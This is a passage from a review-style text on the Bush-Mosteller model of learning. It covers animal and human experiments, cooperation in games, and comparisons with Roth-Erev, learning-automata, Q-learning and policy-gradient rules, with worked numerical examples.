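The agreement is close, but this is partly because Bush and Mosteller estimated the model's two parameters from these same dogs, which made the total number of shocks almost certain to be about right. The switches and the longest run are better evidence, because two parameters leave little room to fit every feature of the record separately. The model also fits the early trials well. A logistic regression, now the usual choice for yes-or-no data, gets the average number of shocks about right but fits those trials badly.

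A good fit does not show that the dogs learned gradually. Theios (1961), in *A Three State Markov Model for Learning*, proposed another model for experiments like this one, where the probability of a response starts at zero and ends near one. In this kind of model, the animal jumps between a few states instead of improving a little on every trial.

### How the parameters are estimated

The dogs provide a simple example of maximum likelihood estimation. Let x be the number by which a shock multiplies q, and suppose a dog gets shocks on trials 1, 2 and 3 and avoids the shock on trial 4. The model gives these four events probabilities of 1, x, x² and 1 − x³, so the probability of the whole record is

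x³(1 − x³).

This probability is largest when x³ is 0.5, which makes x about 0.79. If a second dog first avoids the shock on trial 7, the probability of its record is x¹⁵(1 − x⁶), which is largest when x is about 0.95. To fit one value to both dogs, the researcher multiplies the two expressions and finds the x that makes the product largest, which is about 0.91.

The full calculation estimates both parameters together from all 750 trials, because the results of later trials also depend on how many shocks each dog has avoided. A modern fit gives 0.79 and 0.92 (with uncertainties of about 0.02 and 0.01), almost the same as the original estimates.

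The learning rate, θ, is easier to estimate in a T-maze because the two arms are alike. Suppose the food is always on the left, and a rat learns as much from finding the right arm empty as from finding food in the left arm. Every trial then multiplies the probability of a wrong turn by 1 − θ. A rat that starts at 0.5 makes 0.5/θ wrong turns on average before it has learned the maze. If a group of rats averages five wrong turns, the estimated learning rate is 0.1.

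### Rewards that come only some of the time

The model fits less well when neither choice is always right. In the lamp-guessing task it predicts probability matching, which people did show in many early experiments. Animals often chose the better option more frequently than matching predicts. In one Stanford experiment, they chose it on 85% of trials when the schedule favoured it 65% of the time, and on 95% of trials when the schedule favoured it 80% of the time. Norman pointed out that for rats in a maze, the model's prediction depends on whether a rat that turns the wrong way can go back for the food.

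People also move away from matching when money depends on their guesses. Siegel and Goldstein (1959) asked people to guess which of two lamps would light, with one lamp lighting 75% of the time. People who were paid nothing ended up choosing that lamp about 75% of the time. Those who earned five cents for each correct guess chose it about 86% of the time, and those who also lost five cents for each wrong guess chose it about 95% of the time.

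The linear rule can produce these figures if correct and wrong guesses have different learning rates, θ and β. If p is the probability of guessing the commoner lamp, which lights with probability π, the expected change in p is zero when

θp(1 − p)(2π − 1) = β[(1 − π)p² − π(1 − p)²].

With π at 0.75 and equal learning rates, the solution is 0.75. To raise it to 0.86, β has to fall to about a third of θ, and to raise it to 0.95, β has to fall to about a tenth. So the model fits the group that lost money for mistakes only if mistakes had the least effect on them, relative to successes, which seems backwards. A simpler explanation is that these people cared more about being right and worked out that they should stick to one lamp.

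Practice has a similar effect. When Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) gave people large payments, regular feedback on how well they were doing and long training, many of them came to choose the better option almost every time. All three factors contributed.

A separate problem is how guesses change after a run of the same event. Under the linear rule, each time the left lamp lights, "left" becomes a more likely guess. With a learning rate of 0.1, five left lights in a row raise its probability from 0.7 to 0.82. But Jarvik (1951) found that people became less likely to predict an event after a run of it, as if the other event were due. A group's guesses can therefore match the lamp's frequency on average while its members respond to recent events in the opposite way to what the model predicts.

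### Gradual learning or sudden jumps?

The strongest early evidence against the linear rule came from a memory task. Bower (1961), in *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*, asked 29 people to learn ten pairs, each matching two consonants with the number 1 or 2. They saw the consonants, guessed the number and learned whether they were right. They repeated the shuffled list until they completed two rounds without an error.

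Bower compared two models of what happens to a single pair.

- In the linear model, the probability of an error starts at 0.5 and shrinks by a fixed fraction on every trial.
- In the all-or-none model, the person either knows the pair or does not. Until they know it, they guess and are right half the time. On each trial, they have a fixed chance c of learning it, and they then never get it wrong again.

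Both models predict the same average learning curve, so no amount of data on that curve could distinguish them. People made 1.45 errors per pair on average, which gives a c of 0.344. In the all-or-none model, people know 34.4% of the pairs by the second trial and guess the other 65.6%. Half of those guesses are wrong, which is 32.8% of all pairs. In the linear model with a learning rate of 0.344, every pair has a 32.8% chance of an error on the second trial.

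Some of Bower's comparisons used the order of errors to distinguish the all-or-none model from the linear model. In the all-or-none model, an error means that the person does not yet know the pair, however many times they have seen it. In the linear model, an error on one trial does not help predict the next response, because the probability of an error falls by the same amount whether the guess was right or wrong.

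| Average per pair, unless stated | Observed | All-or-none model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the number of errors | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Trial of the last error | 2.33 | 2.18 | 3.08 |
| Single errors with a correct answer on either side | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Times an error followed an error directly | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Chance of a correct answer after an error | 67% | 67% | 73% |

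The all-or-none model was closer to the data than the linear model on 17 of the 19 statistics where Bower could compare them. He also tested how well each model predicted a response from the three before it. The chi-square statistic, which grows as the fit gets worse, was 9.40 for the all-or-none model and 98.36 for the linear model. Both tests had the same degrees of freedom, and only the linear model was rejected.

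Bower then added the records of 47 more people, for a total of 760 sequences, and for each of the first six trials counted how many errors followed an error on that trial. The number stayed almost constant from trial 1 to trial 6. If learning were gradual, it should have fallen by a quarter with each trial, from 2.05 to about 0.5, by Bower's rough calculation.

Both models treated all ten pairs as equally difficult for everyone. If some pairs were harder, errors would cluster on those pairs even if people learned each one gradually. This could explain part of the pattern, though a linear model with varied learning rates would need more parameters to match what Bower achieved with one.

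The result also counts only partly against Bush and Mosteller. After working on his model for some time, Bower found that they had already published an almost identical one for learning in a single trial. His task has a fixed right answer that a person can remember. In Atkinson and Suppes's two-player experiments, where the right answer kept changing, a model with sudden switches failed to predict the order of choices.

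### Pigeons with no better side

Horner and Staddon (1987), in *Probabilistic choice*, tested the rule on animals that choose freely between two options. In one of their schedules, both sides were equally likely to give food at any moment, but that chance depended on S, the share of the pigeon's recent choices (typically the last 32) that were to the right. The chance of food was highest when S was 0.5 and fell in a straight line on either side, so a pigeon would get the most food by dividing its choices equally.

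The pigeons' values of S tended to cluster around two points, one on each side of 0.5, and the chance of food was the same at both.

Horner and Staddon explained this with a rule that differs from the Bush-Mosteller rule in the size of its steps. Food raises the probability of the side just chosen by a fixed amount, g, and no food lowers it by a fixed amount, h. If s is the probability of choosing right and f is the chance of food, the expected change in s is

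(2s − 1)[fg − (1 − f)h].

This is zero when s is 0.5, and also when f equals h/(g + h). Suppose g is 0.03 and h is 0.01, so the second balance occurs when f is 0.25. Suppose also that f falls steadily from 0.5 when s is 0.5 to 0 when s is 0 or 1. A pigeon that chooses right 60% of the time then has a 40% chance of food, and its preference grows. A pigeon that chooses right 90% of the time has only a 10% chance, and its preference shrinks. The pigeon settles near 75%, or near 25% if it started out favouring the left.

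For a Bush-Mosteller learner, the steps depend on the current probability. If failure has a learning rate of β on both sides, the effects of success cancel out on average, and the expected change is

β(1 − f)(1 − 2s).

This always pushes s towards 0.5. A learner that responds strongly to success may still spend most of its time on one side or the other, because a few lucky choices can change s a lot. But the chance of food doesn't determine where the learner settles.

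The 1987 paper listed the Bush-Mosteller model among the theories that its results did not support. Two years later, in *Stochastic choice models*, Staddon and colleagues (1989) allowed that the two clusters might be consistent with the model and tested this with computer simulations. The simulated Bush-Mosteller learners could produce two clusters, but only the rival rule placed them at points with equal chances of food, as observed. Staddon and colleagues had proposed the rival rule themselves, and the test concerns one unusual schedule. Even so, it identifies a specific fault in the model, because the data favoured steps of constant size over steps that shrink as a habit gets stronger.

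### What players know about a game

If people learn as the model assumes, telling them what their opponent did should make no difference, and experimenters can test this directly.

Mookherjee and Sopher (1994), in *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, had two groups of ten pairs play matching pennies repeatedly. The groups differed in what players could find out about their opponent's past choices and payoffs. This information significantly affected how people played. Those without it showed much more inertia throughout the game, meaning they tended to keep doing what they had been doing.

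Reinforcement is the more plausible account of how the uninformed players behaved, because they had little else to learn from. But the same rule can't explain why the informed players behaved differently, which counts against it as a general account of how people play. In Suppes and Carlsmith's pricing experiment, however, knowing the other firm's price made almost no difference, so the effect of information seems to depend on the game.

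Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, later studied larger games, giving players four or six actions and varying the size of the payoffs. Play departed substantially from equilibrium. A reinforcement model again best explained how play changed over time, but it weighted each action by its average payoff so far, which a Bush-Mosteller learner does not track.

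In the three-player version of matching pennies, several learning rules circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Mukherji, Runkle and McCabe (1994), in *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games*, found that people's average play agreed with the equilibrium when they could see everyone's past choices, even if they did not know the other players' payoffs. The experiment tested theories in which players form expectations about each other. Its result suggests that people make good use of other players' past choices, which are not an input to the Bush-Mosteller rule.

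Reinforcement learning does not always fit best, even when players have limited information. Van Huyck and colleagues (1996) studied a coordination game with many possible actions, in which players saw too little to work out how often the others had chosen each one. A model that assumed players knew these frequencies still predicted the speed of convergence better than reinforcement learning did. The players evidently learned faster than reinforcement alone would allow.

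### Moody conditional cooperation

The rule has had more success with cooperation in groups. In many experiments, people are more likely to cooperate if more of the others cooperated in the previous round, a pattern called *conditional cooperation*. Some experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks found a variant called *moody conditional cooperation*, in which people follow this pattern only if they cooperated in the previous round themselves. People who defected respond little to what the others did, or become slightly less likely to cooperate when more of the others cooperated.

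In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) showed that players who see only their own payoffs can produce the same pattern, so people need not be watching each other and reciprocating when they are in the mood. They simulated 100 players on a square grid, each playing with four neighbours for 25 rounds. A player took the same action towards all four and received the average payoff, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The players used the aspiration version of the rule, with the tanh formula for the stimulus that Masuda and Nakamura had used, and 20% of their actions were mistakes.

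Suppose a player has an aspiration level A of 0.5 and a sensitivity β of 0.4, and currently cooperates with probability 0.5. The table shows how the payoff from one round changes this probability.

| Neighbours who cooperated | Payoff if the player cooperated | New probability | Payoff if the player defected | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.23 |
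| 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.03 |

A cooperator earns more when more neighbours cooperate, and so becomes more likely to cooperate again. A defector earns at least 1 whatever the neighbours do, which is always satisfactory, and so becomes more likely to defect again. In the full simulations, recent defectors' probability of cooperating stayed constant or fell only mildly as more neighbours cooperated. Many of them were already unlikely to cooperate, and mistakes kept the probability from getting close to zero.

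Cooperation in the simulations also fell over about the first 20 rounds and then levelled off, roughly as it does in laboratory experiments. The moody pattern also appeared without the grid, in random networks and in groups of five where everyone played with everyone. A similar rule reproduced it in the *public goods game*, where each player decides how much to pay into a pool that benefits the whole group. The pattern depended on learning, since it did not appear when players followed a fixed strategy of cooperating until others defected, even if they made some mistakes.

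To match the experiments, the aspiration level A has to lie between 0, the payoff for cooperating alone, and 1, the payoff for mutual defection. If A is 2, a player whose probability of cooperating is 0.5 and whose neighbours all defect moves to 0.17 after cooperating and 0.69 after defecting. Players who had just defected would then be more likely to cooperate next than those who had just cooperated, contrary to what experimenters have seen. Yet pairs of players learn lasting cooperation when their aspirations are between 1 and 3, so the players who resemble people in these experiments are not the ones who learn to cooperate with each other.

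### Cooperation on networks

Evolutionary game theory predicts that cooperation does better when people interact with fixed neighbours, because cooperators can cluster together. Most experiments with people found no such effect. The exception was a 2014 experiment by Rand and colleagues, in which a fixed network helped cooperation when the benefit of cooperating, divided by its cost, was larger than the number of neighbours.

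In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) asked whether aspiration learners would show the same exception. They placed simulated players on a ring. For each neighbour, a cooperator lost 1 unit of payoff and the neighbour gained either 2 or 6. The players changed places at random after every round in half of the simulations and kept their places in the rest.

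Fixed places clearly increased cooperation only when the benefit was 6 and players had few neighbours, as in the experiments. The payoffs with two neighbours and an aspiration level of 1 suggest why. If the benefit is 6, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns an average of 2, which exceeds the aspiration level, so neighbouring cooperators can reinforce each other's cooperation. If the benefit is 2, even a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 1, which does not exceed the aspiration level, so nothing reinforces cooperation.

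The simulations matched the experiments on when a network helps, across a fairly wide range of aspiration levels and mistake rates. But Ezaki and Masuda compared them with published results only in outline and did not fit the rule to anyone's choices.

### Fitting the rule to people's decisions

In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) fitted the model to people's decisions in two games. People played 20 rounds of each game in groups of four. They made 4,000 decisions in total, which works out at 100 people. In a four-person Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator gave up some money, which was doubled and divided among the other three. In a public goods game, each person could pay up to 25 units into a pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a person got back only 0.4 of each unit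 they paid in. Some people kept the same partners throughout, and others had new ones every round.

Horita and colleagues used maximum likelihood to fit four models to the results:

- conditional cooperation, which depends on how much the others cooperated in the last round;
- moody conditional cooperation, which also depends on the player's own last action;
- the Bush-Mosteller model with a fixed aspiration level;
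- the Roth-Erev model, another reinforcement rule, which keeps a score for each action.

They ranked the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where a lower value is better. The AIC falls as a model gives the observed choices a higher probability and rises with each extra parameter.

| Game | Partners | Best model by AIC | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Same | Roth-Erev | Bush-Mosteller second, moody third, conditional last |
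| Prisoner's Dilemma | Changing | Bush-Mosteller | Roth-Erev second, moody third, conditional last |
| Public goods | Same | Moody | Conditional last |
| Public goods | Changing | One of the two reinforcement models | Moody third, conditional last |

The moody model and the two reinforcement models had similar prediction errors in both public goods conditions and in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same partners. The reinforcement models predicted clearly better in the Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners, where people could not reward or punish the same partners later and their cooperation did not depend on what others had done in the last round. Horita and colleagues also fitted a *directional learning* model to the public goods game. This model assumes that people keep changing their contribution in whichever direction has paid off, and it did worse than all four of the other models.

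The result is harder to interpret because the pattern of cooperation differed slightly from the moody one in earlier experiments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same partners, people cooperated more when others had cooperated, even if they themselves had just defected. Their own last action changed how often they cooperated overall, but not how strongly they responded to others.

The best-fitting aspiration level was also below the lowest possible payoff in both games, so every outcome counts as a success. Even a cooperator whom everyone else exploits becomes more likely to cooperate again. In the simulations of Ezaki and colleagues, the conditional and moody patterns mostly disappeared when every outcome was satisfactory. The aspiration level that Horita and colleagues estimated from people therefore differs from the one that produced the moody pattern in those simulations, although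 simulations with their fitted models did reproduce the pattern they had observed.

### Do people actually use the rule?

Simulations show that reinforcement is enough to produce conditional cooperation, but not that it is the reason people cooperate conditionally. Similarly, the average learning curve in Bower's experiment did not show that people learned gradually.

The experiment by Horita and colleagues can't show whether people were reciprocating, learning from their payoffs or doing both, because participants saw what everyone in their group had done and earned after every round. The two explanations are hard to separate in such games because a person's payoff rises whenever others cooperate. Adding random bonuses unrelated to anyone's choices could help separate them. A reinforcement learner who happened to cooperate just before a bonus would become more likely to cooperate again,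 while a person who was reciprocating would not.

Differences between people also make the model's fit harder to interpret. Horita and colleagues found that people who cooperated more in one game tended to contribute more in the other, with a correlation of 0.28 for those who kept the same partners and 0.58 for those whose partners changed. If some people are simply more cooperative, those who cooperate in one round will be more likely to cooperate in the next even if nobody learns anything. A reinforcement model with a very low aspiration level also predicts that people will repeat their choices, so part of its good fit may come from stable habits instead of learning.

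Some researchers already use the rule in place of real people. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, used it for three players in a simulated public goods game and trained an AI agent as the fourth. The agent was trained to get the others to contribute more, and it could influence them only through its own contributions. Over 10,000 games of 25 rounds, one version of the agent raised total contributions by 8.22% and another by 8.85%, compared with games between four Bush-Mosteller players.

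Kulkarni and Brunswicker studied only simulated players, which they checked by comparing how the players responded to others with the patterns in the two earlier papers on moody cooperation. They set the aspiration level at 1, which is what each player earns if nobody contributes. A player who contributes everything while the others contribute nothing earns only 0.4, which is below that level. In contrast, the values that Horita and colleagues estimated imply that real players would never earn less than they aspire to. An agent that learned to influence the simulated players might therefore need a different approach with people.

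## How does it compare with other rules that learn from payoffs alone?

In experiments by Horita and colleagues, the Bush-Mosteller model's closest rival was the Roth-Erev model, whose players also know only their own choices and payoffs. Several other rules need equally little information. The rules differ in what the learner stores, which affects how fast it learns, whether it can get stuck and how well it adapts when payoffs change.

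### Roth-Erev: adding up the payoffs

Ianni (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*, describes the basic Roth-Erev rule as an urn that holds balls of one colour for each action. The player draws a ball at random, takes the action of that colour, puts the ball back and adds as many balls of the same colour as the payoff. If the action had probability x, the urn held T balls and the payoff is u, then

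new x = x + [u/(T + u)](1 − x).

This is the Cross rule with u/(T + u) in place of θu. Because T grows with every payoff, the steps shrink as the player gains experience. Psychologists call this pattern of large early improvements and smaller later ones the *power law of practice*.

The table shows how both rules respond to the four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one after another. The Cross learner has a learning rate of 0.5 and divides each payoff by 4. The urn starts with 2.5 balls for each action, so the first step is the same under both rules.

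| Outcome of the round | Payoff | Cooperation, Cross rule | Balls for cooperating, defecting | Cooperation, Roth-Erev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.500 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.500 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0.688 | 5.5, 2.5 | 0.688 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0.602 | 5.5, 3.5 | 0.611 |
| Only this player cooperates | 0 | 0.602 | 5.5, 3.5 | 0.611 |
| Only the other player cooperates | 4 | 0.301 | 5.5, 7.5 | 0.423 |

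The gap widens with experience. After a hundred passes through these four outcomes, another round of mutual cooperation raises the probability of cooperating by 0.29 under the Cross rule but only 0.002 under Roth-Erev.

The order of the outcomes also matters less for the Roth-Erev player. The urn contains the total payoff from each action, so the same four outcomes in reverse order again leave the player at 0.423. The Cross learner would end at 0.512 instead of 0.301, because the most recent payoff counts most.

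Under the Roth-Erev rule, a player's next choice probabilities depend on the total reinforcement accumulated so far, as well as on the current probabilities and the latest payoff. Food would therefore change a rat's habits much less after 200 trials than after two. *Network formation by reinforcement learning* contrasts such accumulating processes with the Bush-Mosteller model, which is path-independent because past trials affect the next probabilities only through the current ones.

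### Shrinking steps and lock-in

A single Cross learner can repeat a worse action forever, because each payoff from that action cuts the probability of the alternative by a fixed fraction. In the urn, the alternative's probability falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/n after n trials, which is slow enough to rule out an endless run of the worse action.

Suppose the worse action always pays 0.5 and the urn starts with one ball for each action. The chance that the player has never tried the better action after n trials is then

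6/[(n + 2)(n + 3)].

This chance of never having tried the better action is 3.8% after 10 trials and 0.06% after 100, and it tends to zero. For a Cross learner with the same first step, the chance is 6.7% after 10 trials and levels off at about 5%.

Ianni cites a stronger result by Aldo Rustichini. A single learner of the Roth-Erev kind ends up taking the action with the highest expected payoff with probability 1, provided that only one action has it. *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of rules if their steps shrink in the right way.

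A Roth-Erev learner's shrinking steps suit stable payoffs but make it slow to adapt when payoffs change. Suppose it has 800 balls for the left arm and 10 for the right when the payoffs change, so that left now yields 0.4 and right yields 0.8. If it followed its expected motion exactly, it would need about 240,000 trials to become as likely to choose right as left. A Cross learner starting with the same choice probabilities and a learning rate of 0.2 would need fewer than 60.

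In games, the payoffs change whenever the other players learn, so Rustichini's guarantee doesn't apply. Ianni uses matching pennies to show how strongly play depends on the size of the urn. If the players scale the urn's total back to a constant after each round, their steps stop shrinking, the rule behaves like the Cross rule, and play ends in a pure outcome. Martin Posch showed that if the total instead grows steadily with the number of rounds, play can keep cycling along the closed loops of the replicator dynamics.

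Later versions of the Roth-Erev rule fall between these cases because they include forgetting. If the player discards a tenth of the balls before adding each payoff, the total levels off at about ten times the average payoff. From then on, an average payoff moves the player about a tenth of the way towards certainty, much as in a Bush-Mosteller model with a learning rate of 0.1.

A modeller can also combine a rule of this family with another source of judgement. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025), a language model reads each day's travel experience and marks the routes that deserve reinforcement. A fixed formula with shrinking steps then changes the probabilities. In standard traffic networks, route choices settled close to equilibrium under this method but stayed unstable when the language model made the whole adjustment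 itself.

### What slowing down does to cooperation

In their 2002 paper *Stochastic Collusion and the Power Law of Learning*, Flache and Macy built a general reinforcement model that contains Bush-Mosteller and Roth-Erev as special cases. They found that both can produce cooperation through a lucky run. Combining the models also exposed an assumption in the Roth-Erev model that learning slows after success and speeds up after failure. They simulated the effects of this assumption in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

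In a simplified version, each action has a score, and the player chooses actions in proportion to their scores. After each round, the payoff minus an aspiration level of 2 is added to the score of the action taken, so mutual defection lowers the score for defecting by 1. If both scores start at 5, three rounds of mutual defection raise the probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 0.56, then 0.63, then 0.71. Each step is larger than the last because the total score is shrinking, whereas under the Bush-Mosteller rule the steps would get smaller. Payoffs below the aspiration level therefore help these players move away from mutual defection. A full model would also need a floor to keep the scores positive.

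Success has the opposite effect. The table compares two pairs whose first step after mutual cooperation is the same size. The Bush-Mosteller pair has a learning rate of 0.5, and the other pair's scores start at 1.5.

| After 20 rounds of mutual cooperation | Bush-Mosteller | Accumulating scores |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's probability of defecting | 0.16% | 6.5% |
| Chance that the next 20 rounds are also all cooperative | 99% | 14% |

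The second pair can't cooperate for ever without a lapse, for the same reason that a single urn learner can't repeat one action for ever. A lapse late in the run does little damage, since one payoff barely changes a large score. But a lone defector earns 2 more than its aspiration level and a mutual cooperator only 1 more, so defection's share of the total tends to grow again. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the slowdown in learning that keeps a single learner from getting stuck on a bad action also keeps two players from making cooperation permanent.

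### Learning automata

Engineers arrived at the same linear rules while working on a different problem, which was how to control a process without knowing how it responds, or even the probabilities of its responses. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata*, compare this with a student who chooses among several answers while a teacher says "right" or "wrong" but is sometimes mistaken. The student has to find the answer that the teacher rejects least often.

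A *learning automaton* is a device that chooses actions at random and adjusts their probabilities after each response from its environment. Narendra and Thathachar trace the first such models to mathematical psychology and to Bush and Mosteller's book. Engineers knew the reward-inaction rule as the "linear reward-inaction scheme", which Shapiro and Narendra had devised independently. The categories of learning automata also cover those that use payoffs of any size between 0 and 1, as the Cross rule does. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) classes Cross learning as a learning automaton.

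Psychologists had asked whether the rule describes an animal. Engineers asked whether it performs well, and defined several standards for its average rate of failure:

- an *expedient* automaton eventually fails less often than one that chooses at random;
- an *optimal* automaton ends up failing only as often as the best action does;
- an *ε-optimal* automaton can come as close to that as its designer wants, with a suitable learning rate.

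By these standards, the reward-penalty rat in the earlier maze is expedient because it does better than chance, but not optimal because it does worse than a rat that always turns left. The reward-inaction rule is only ε-optimal, because some risk of lock-in remains at every learning rate. Engineers at first reported that it was optimal, an error that Narendra and Thathachar correct.

According to *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (2017), automata appealed to designers because they are simple and need little computation. They also don't require the designer to specify which actions are similar. A method that improves its settings in small steps can stop at a local peak, while an automaton may try any action at any time.

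*Perturbed* automata occasionally take an action at random. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), this change removes the absorbing states that are not Nash equilibria. The mutation term of Bauer and colleagues plays a similar role.

### Q-learning

A Q-learner stores an estimate of what each action is worth and derives its choices from these estimates. In the simplest version, after an action with estimate Q brings a payoff r,

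new Q = Q + α(r − Q),

where α is a learning rate. The estimates of the other actions stay the same. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) studies learners who turn estimates into choices with the Boltzmann formula, which makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(Q/τ). The number τ is the *temperature*. A low temperature favours the action with the highest estimate, and a high one makes choices more even.

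Suppose a Q-learning rat estimates the payoff at 0.6 for the left arm and 0.4 for the right, with α and τ both at 0.1. It goes left with probability 0.881. If it then receives a payoff of 0.5 for going left, its estimate for that arm falls to 0.59 and the probability falls to 0.870. A Cross learner with the same starting probability and payoff would become more likely to go left, since every payoff above zero is a reward in Cross's model. For the Q-learner, the estimate for each action works like an aspiration level.

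Adding the same amount to every payoff raises all of a Q-learner's estimates equally in the long run and leaves its choices unchanged, but it can change where Cross learners settle. A Q-learner also keeps its estimate of the right arm even if it rarely goes there, so it can use that estimate if the left arm gets worse.

With a positive temperature, the learner never completely stops trying any action. Once its estimates have reached the true averages of 0.8 and 0.4, it goes left 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 88% at 0.2. A rat that doesn't explore and always picks the higher estimate could get stuck on the right. If both estimates start at zero and it happens to find food there first, it will never try the left.

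According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, when learning is slow, a Q-learner's average path follows the replicator equation divided by the temperature τ, plus a term that pushes the action probabilities towards equality. This result is exact only if the learner corrects for how often it updates each action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, two such learners with τ = 0.1 each end up cooperating 7.6% of the time.

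Q-learning can also account for future payoffs, which the Bush-Mosteller rule cannot. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) explains that the full version keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation, which includes expected later rewards. The learner takes the payoff r and adds the best value available in the next situation, multiplied by a discount factor below 1. It can then learn to accept a poor payoff now that leads to better ones later.

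### A contest over cutting ties

In *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, Weng and Lee (2025) compared the two rules in simulated networks of up to 100,000 players. Players had four neighbours on average and played a Prisoner's Dilemma with each. In the comparison, the payoffs were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.18 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.18 for cooperating against a defector.

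At set intervals, a player who had cooperated with a defecting neighbour could cut the tie and find a new partner. The interval ranged from one round to 10,000. In one condition players used Q-learning to decide when to cut ties, and in another they used the aspiration version of the Bush-Mosteller rule. In a third, they cut ties with a fixed probability of 0.1 and chose new partners at random.

| How players found new partners | Q-learning | Bush-Mosteller |
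|---|---|---|
| At random | High cooperation at most intervals, with a dip at 100 rounds | Moderate cooperation, with a dip at middle intervals |
| By looking for cooperators or similar players | Above 80% at every interval | A clear fall around 1,000 rounds, then a partial recovery |

Both rules led to more cooperation than the fixed probability did. Weng and Lee attribute Q-learning's advantage to its estimate of a partner's long-term value, which matters more when decisions are rare.

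The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the conditions differed in other ways. The Bush-Mosteller players made a random decision 20% of the time and the Q-learners only 2%. Weng and Lee set the Bush-Mosteller parameter A at 1.1 but describe it once as a constant aspiration level and once as the speed at which aspirations adapt. If it is a constant aspiration level, the payoff from a single round of mutual cooperation is below it. If payoffs also add up over the interval, the total from 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation is so far above it that the player reacts with the largest possible step. The comparison did not include a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero, which would have tested the role of foresight directly.

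The contest is also weak evidence about which rule makes players cooperate, because the Bush-Mosteller rule controlled only the cutting of ties, while Q-learning controlled the choice between cooperating and defecting. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports that Q-learners move to defection in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma unless another mechanism supports cooperation. In the contest, the freedom to leave defectors was such a mechanism.

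### Policy gradient

*Policy gradient* methods adjust choice probabilities in the direction that raises the expected payoff fastest. The reward-inaction rule does almost the same thing without calculating a gradient.

Take the rat that finds food on 80% of left turns and 40% of right turns. If it goes left with probability p, its expected payoff is

V = 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p).

The gradient is the slope of V, 0.4. The reward-inaction rule changes p by θp(1 − p) × 0.4 on average, which is the gradient multiplied by θp(1 − p). With more actions, the probability xᵢ of each action changes on average by θxᵢ(uᵢ − ū), so the step again depends on the action's current probability. The learner therefore improves slowly when it rarely takes the better action.

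Modern policy gradient learners usually store a preference hᵢ for each action and make its probability proportional to e^(hᵢ), a formula known as *softmax*. In the standard method called REINFORCE, after action i brings a payoff u,

- hᵢ rises by ηu(1 − xᵢ), where η is the learning rate;
- the preference for each other action j falls by ηuxⱼ.

These are exactly the steps of the Cross rule, but applied to the learner's preferences instead of its probabilities. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) points out the same parallel for the average step, where the gradient for the preferences has the form of the replicator equation for the probabilities.

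The difference matters most when the learner is nearly certain to choose one action. With two actions, the softmax learner's probability p of choosing either one changes, on average, 2p(1 − p) times as fast as that of a Cross learner with the same learning rate. That is half as fast when p is 0.5 and about a fiftieth as fast when p is 0.01. A strong habit is therefore slow to change, even when it is wrong. It also becomes absolute slowly. If one action keeps being rewarded, the probability of the other falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, as in the urn, so the learner will eventually try it again.

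*Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a revised version of the study, simulates populations of 200,000 learners who meet in random pairs. The earlier version describes how policy gradient learners behave in three games. In the Stag Hunt, they quickly converged on hunting hares, the safe but less rewarding choice. In Hawk-Dove, a game like Chicken, they split into players who almost always fought and players who almost always yielded, although the population's average matched the mixed equilibrium.

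In rock-paper-scissors, the players split into three groups, each almost always playing a single action. Most players stayed stuck on their action, while a few kept switching to the one that beat the largest group. Bouteiller and colleagues attributed this to the softmax formula, under which the gradient almost vanishes when one action's probability is close to 1. Lahkar and Seymour's populations of Cross learners could also reach an average that few members were close to.

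But these simulated players had more information than the rat. To save computing time, Bouteiller and colleagues calculated each step from the payoff table and the opponent's exact probabilities, so no player's habits depended on a lucky payoff. The splits therefore did not come from the accidents that cause lock-in in a Cross learner.

### The rules side by side

The table describes a single learner whose actions have fixed average payoffs, all above zero.

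| Rule | What the learner stores | How the step size changes | Can it lock in on a worse action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross rule and reward-inaction | A probability for each action | Constant learning rate; a reward adds less as a habit gets stronger | Yes, though rarely with a low learning rate |
| Reward-penalty | A probability for each action | Constant learning rate; a failure takes away more as a habit gets stronger | No, but it usually keeps taking the worse action sometimes |
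| Roth-Erev, without forgetting | Total payoffs for each action | Shrinks as payoffs accumulate | No, but it may take very long to correct a habit |
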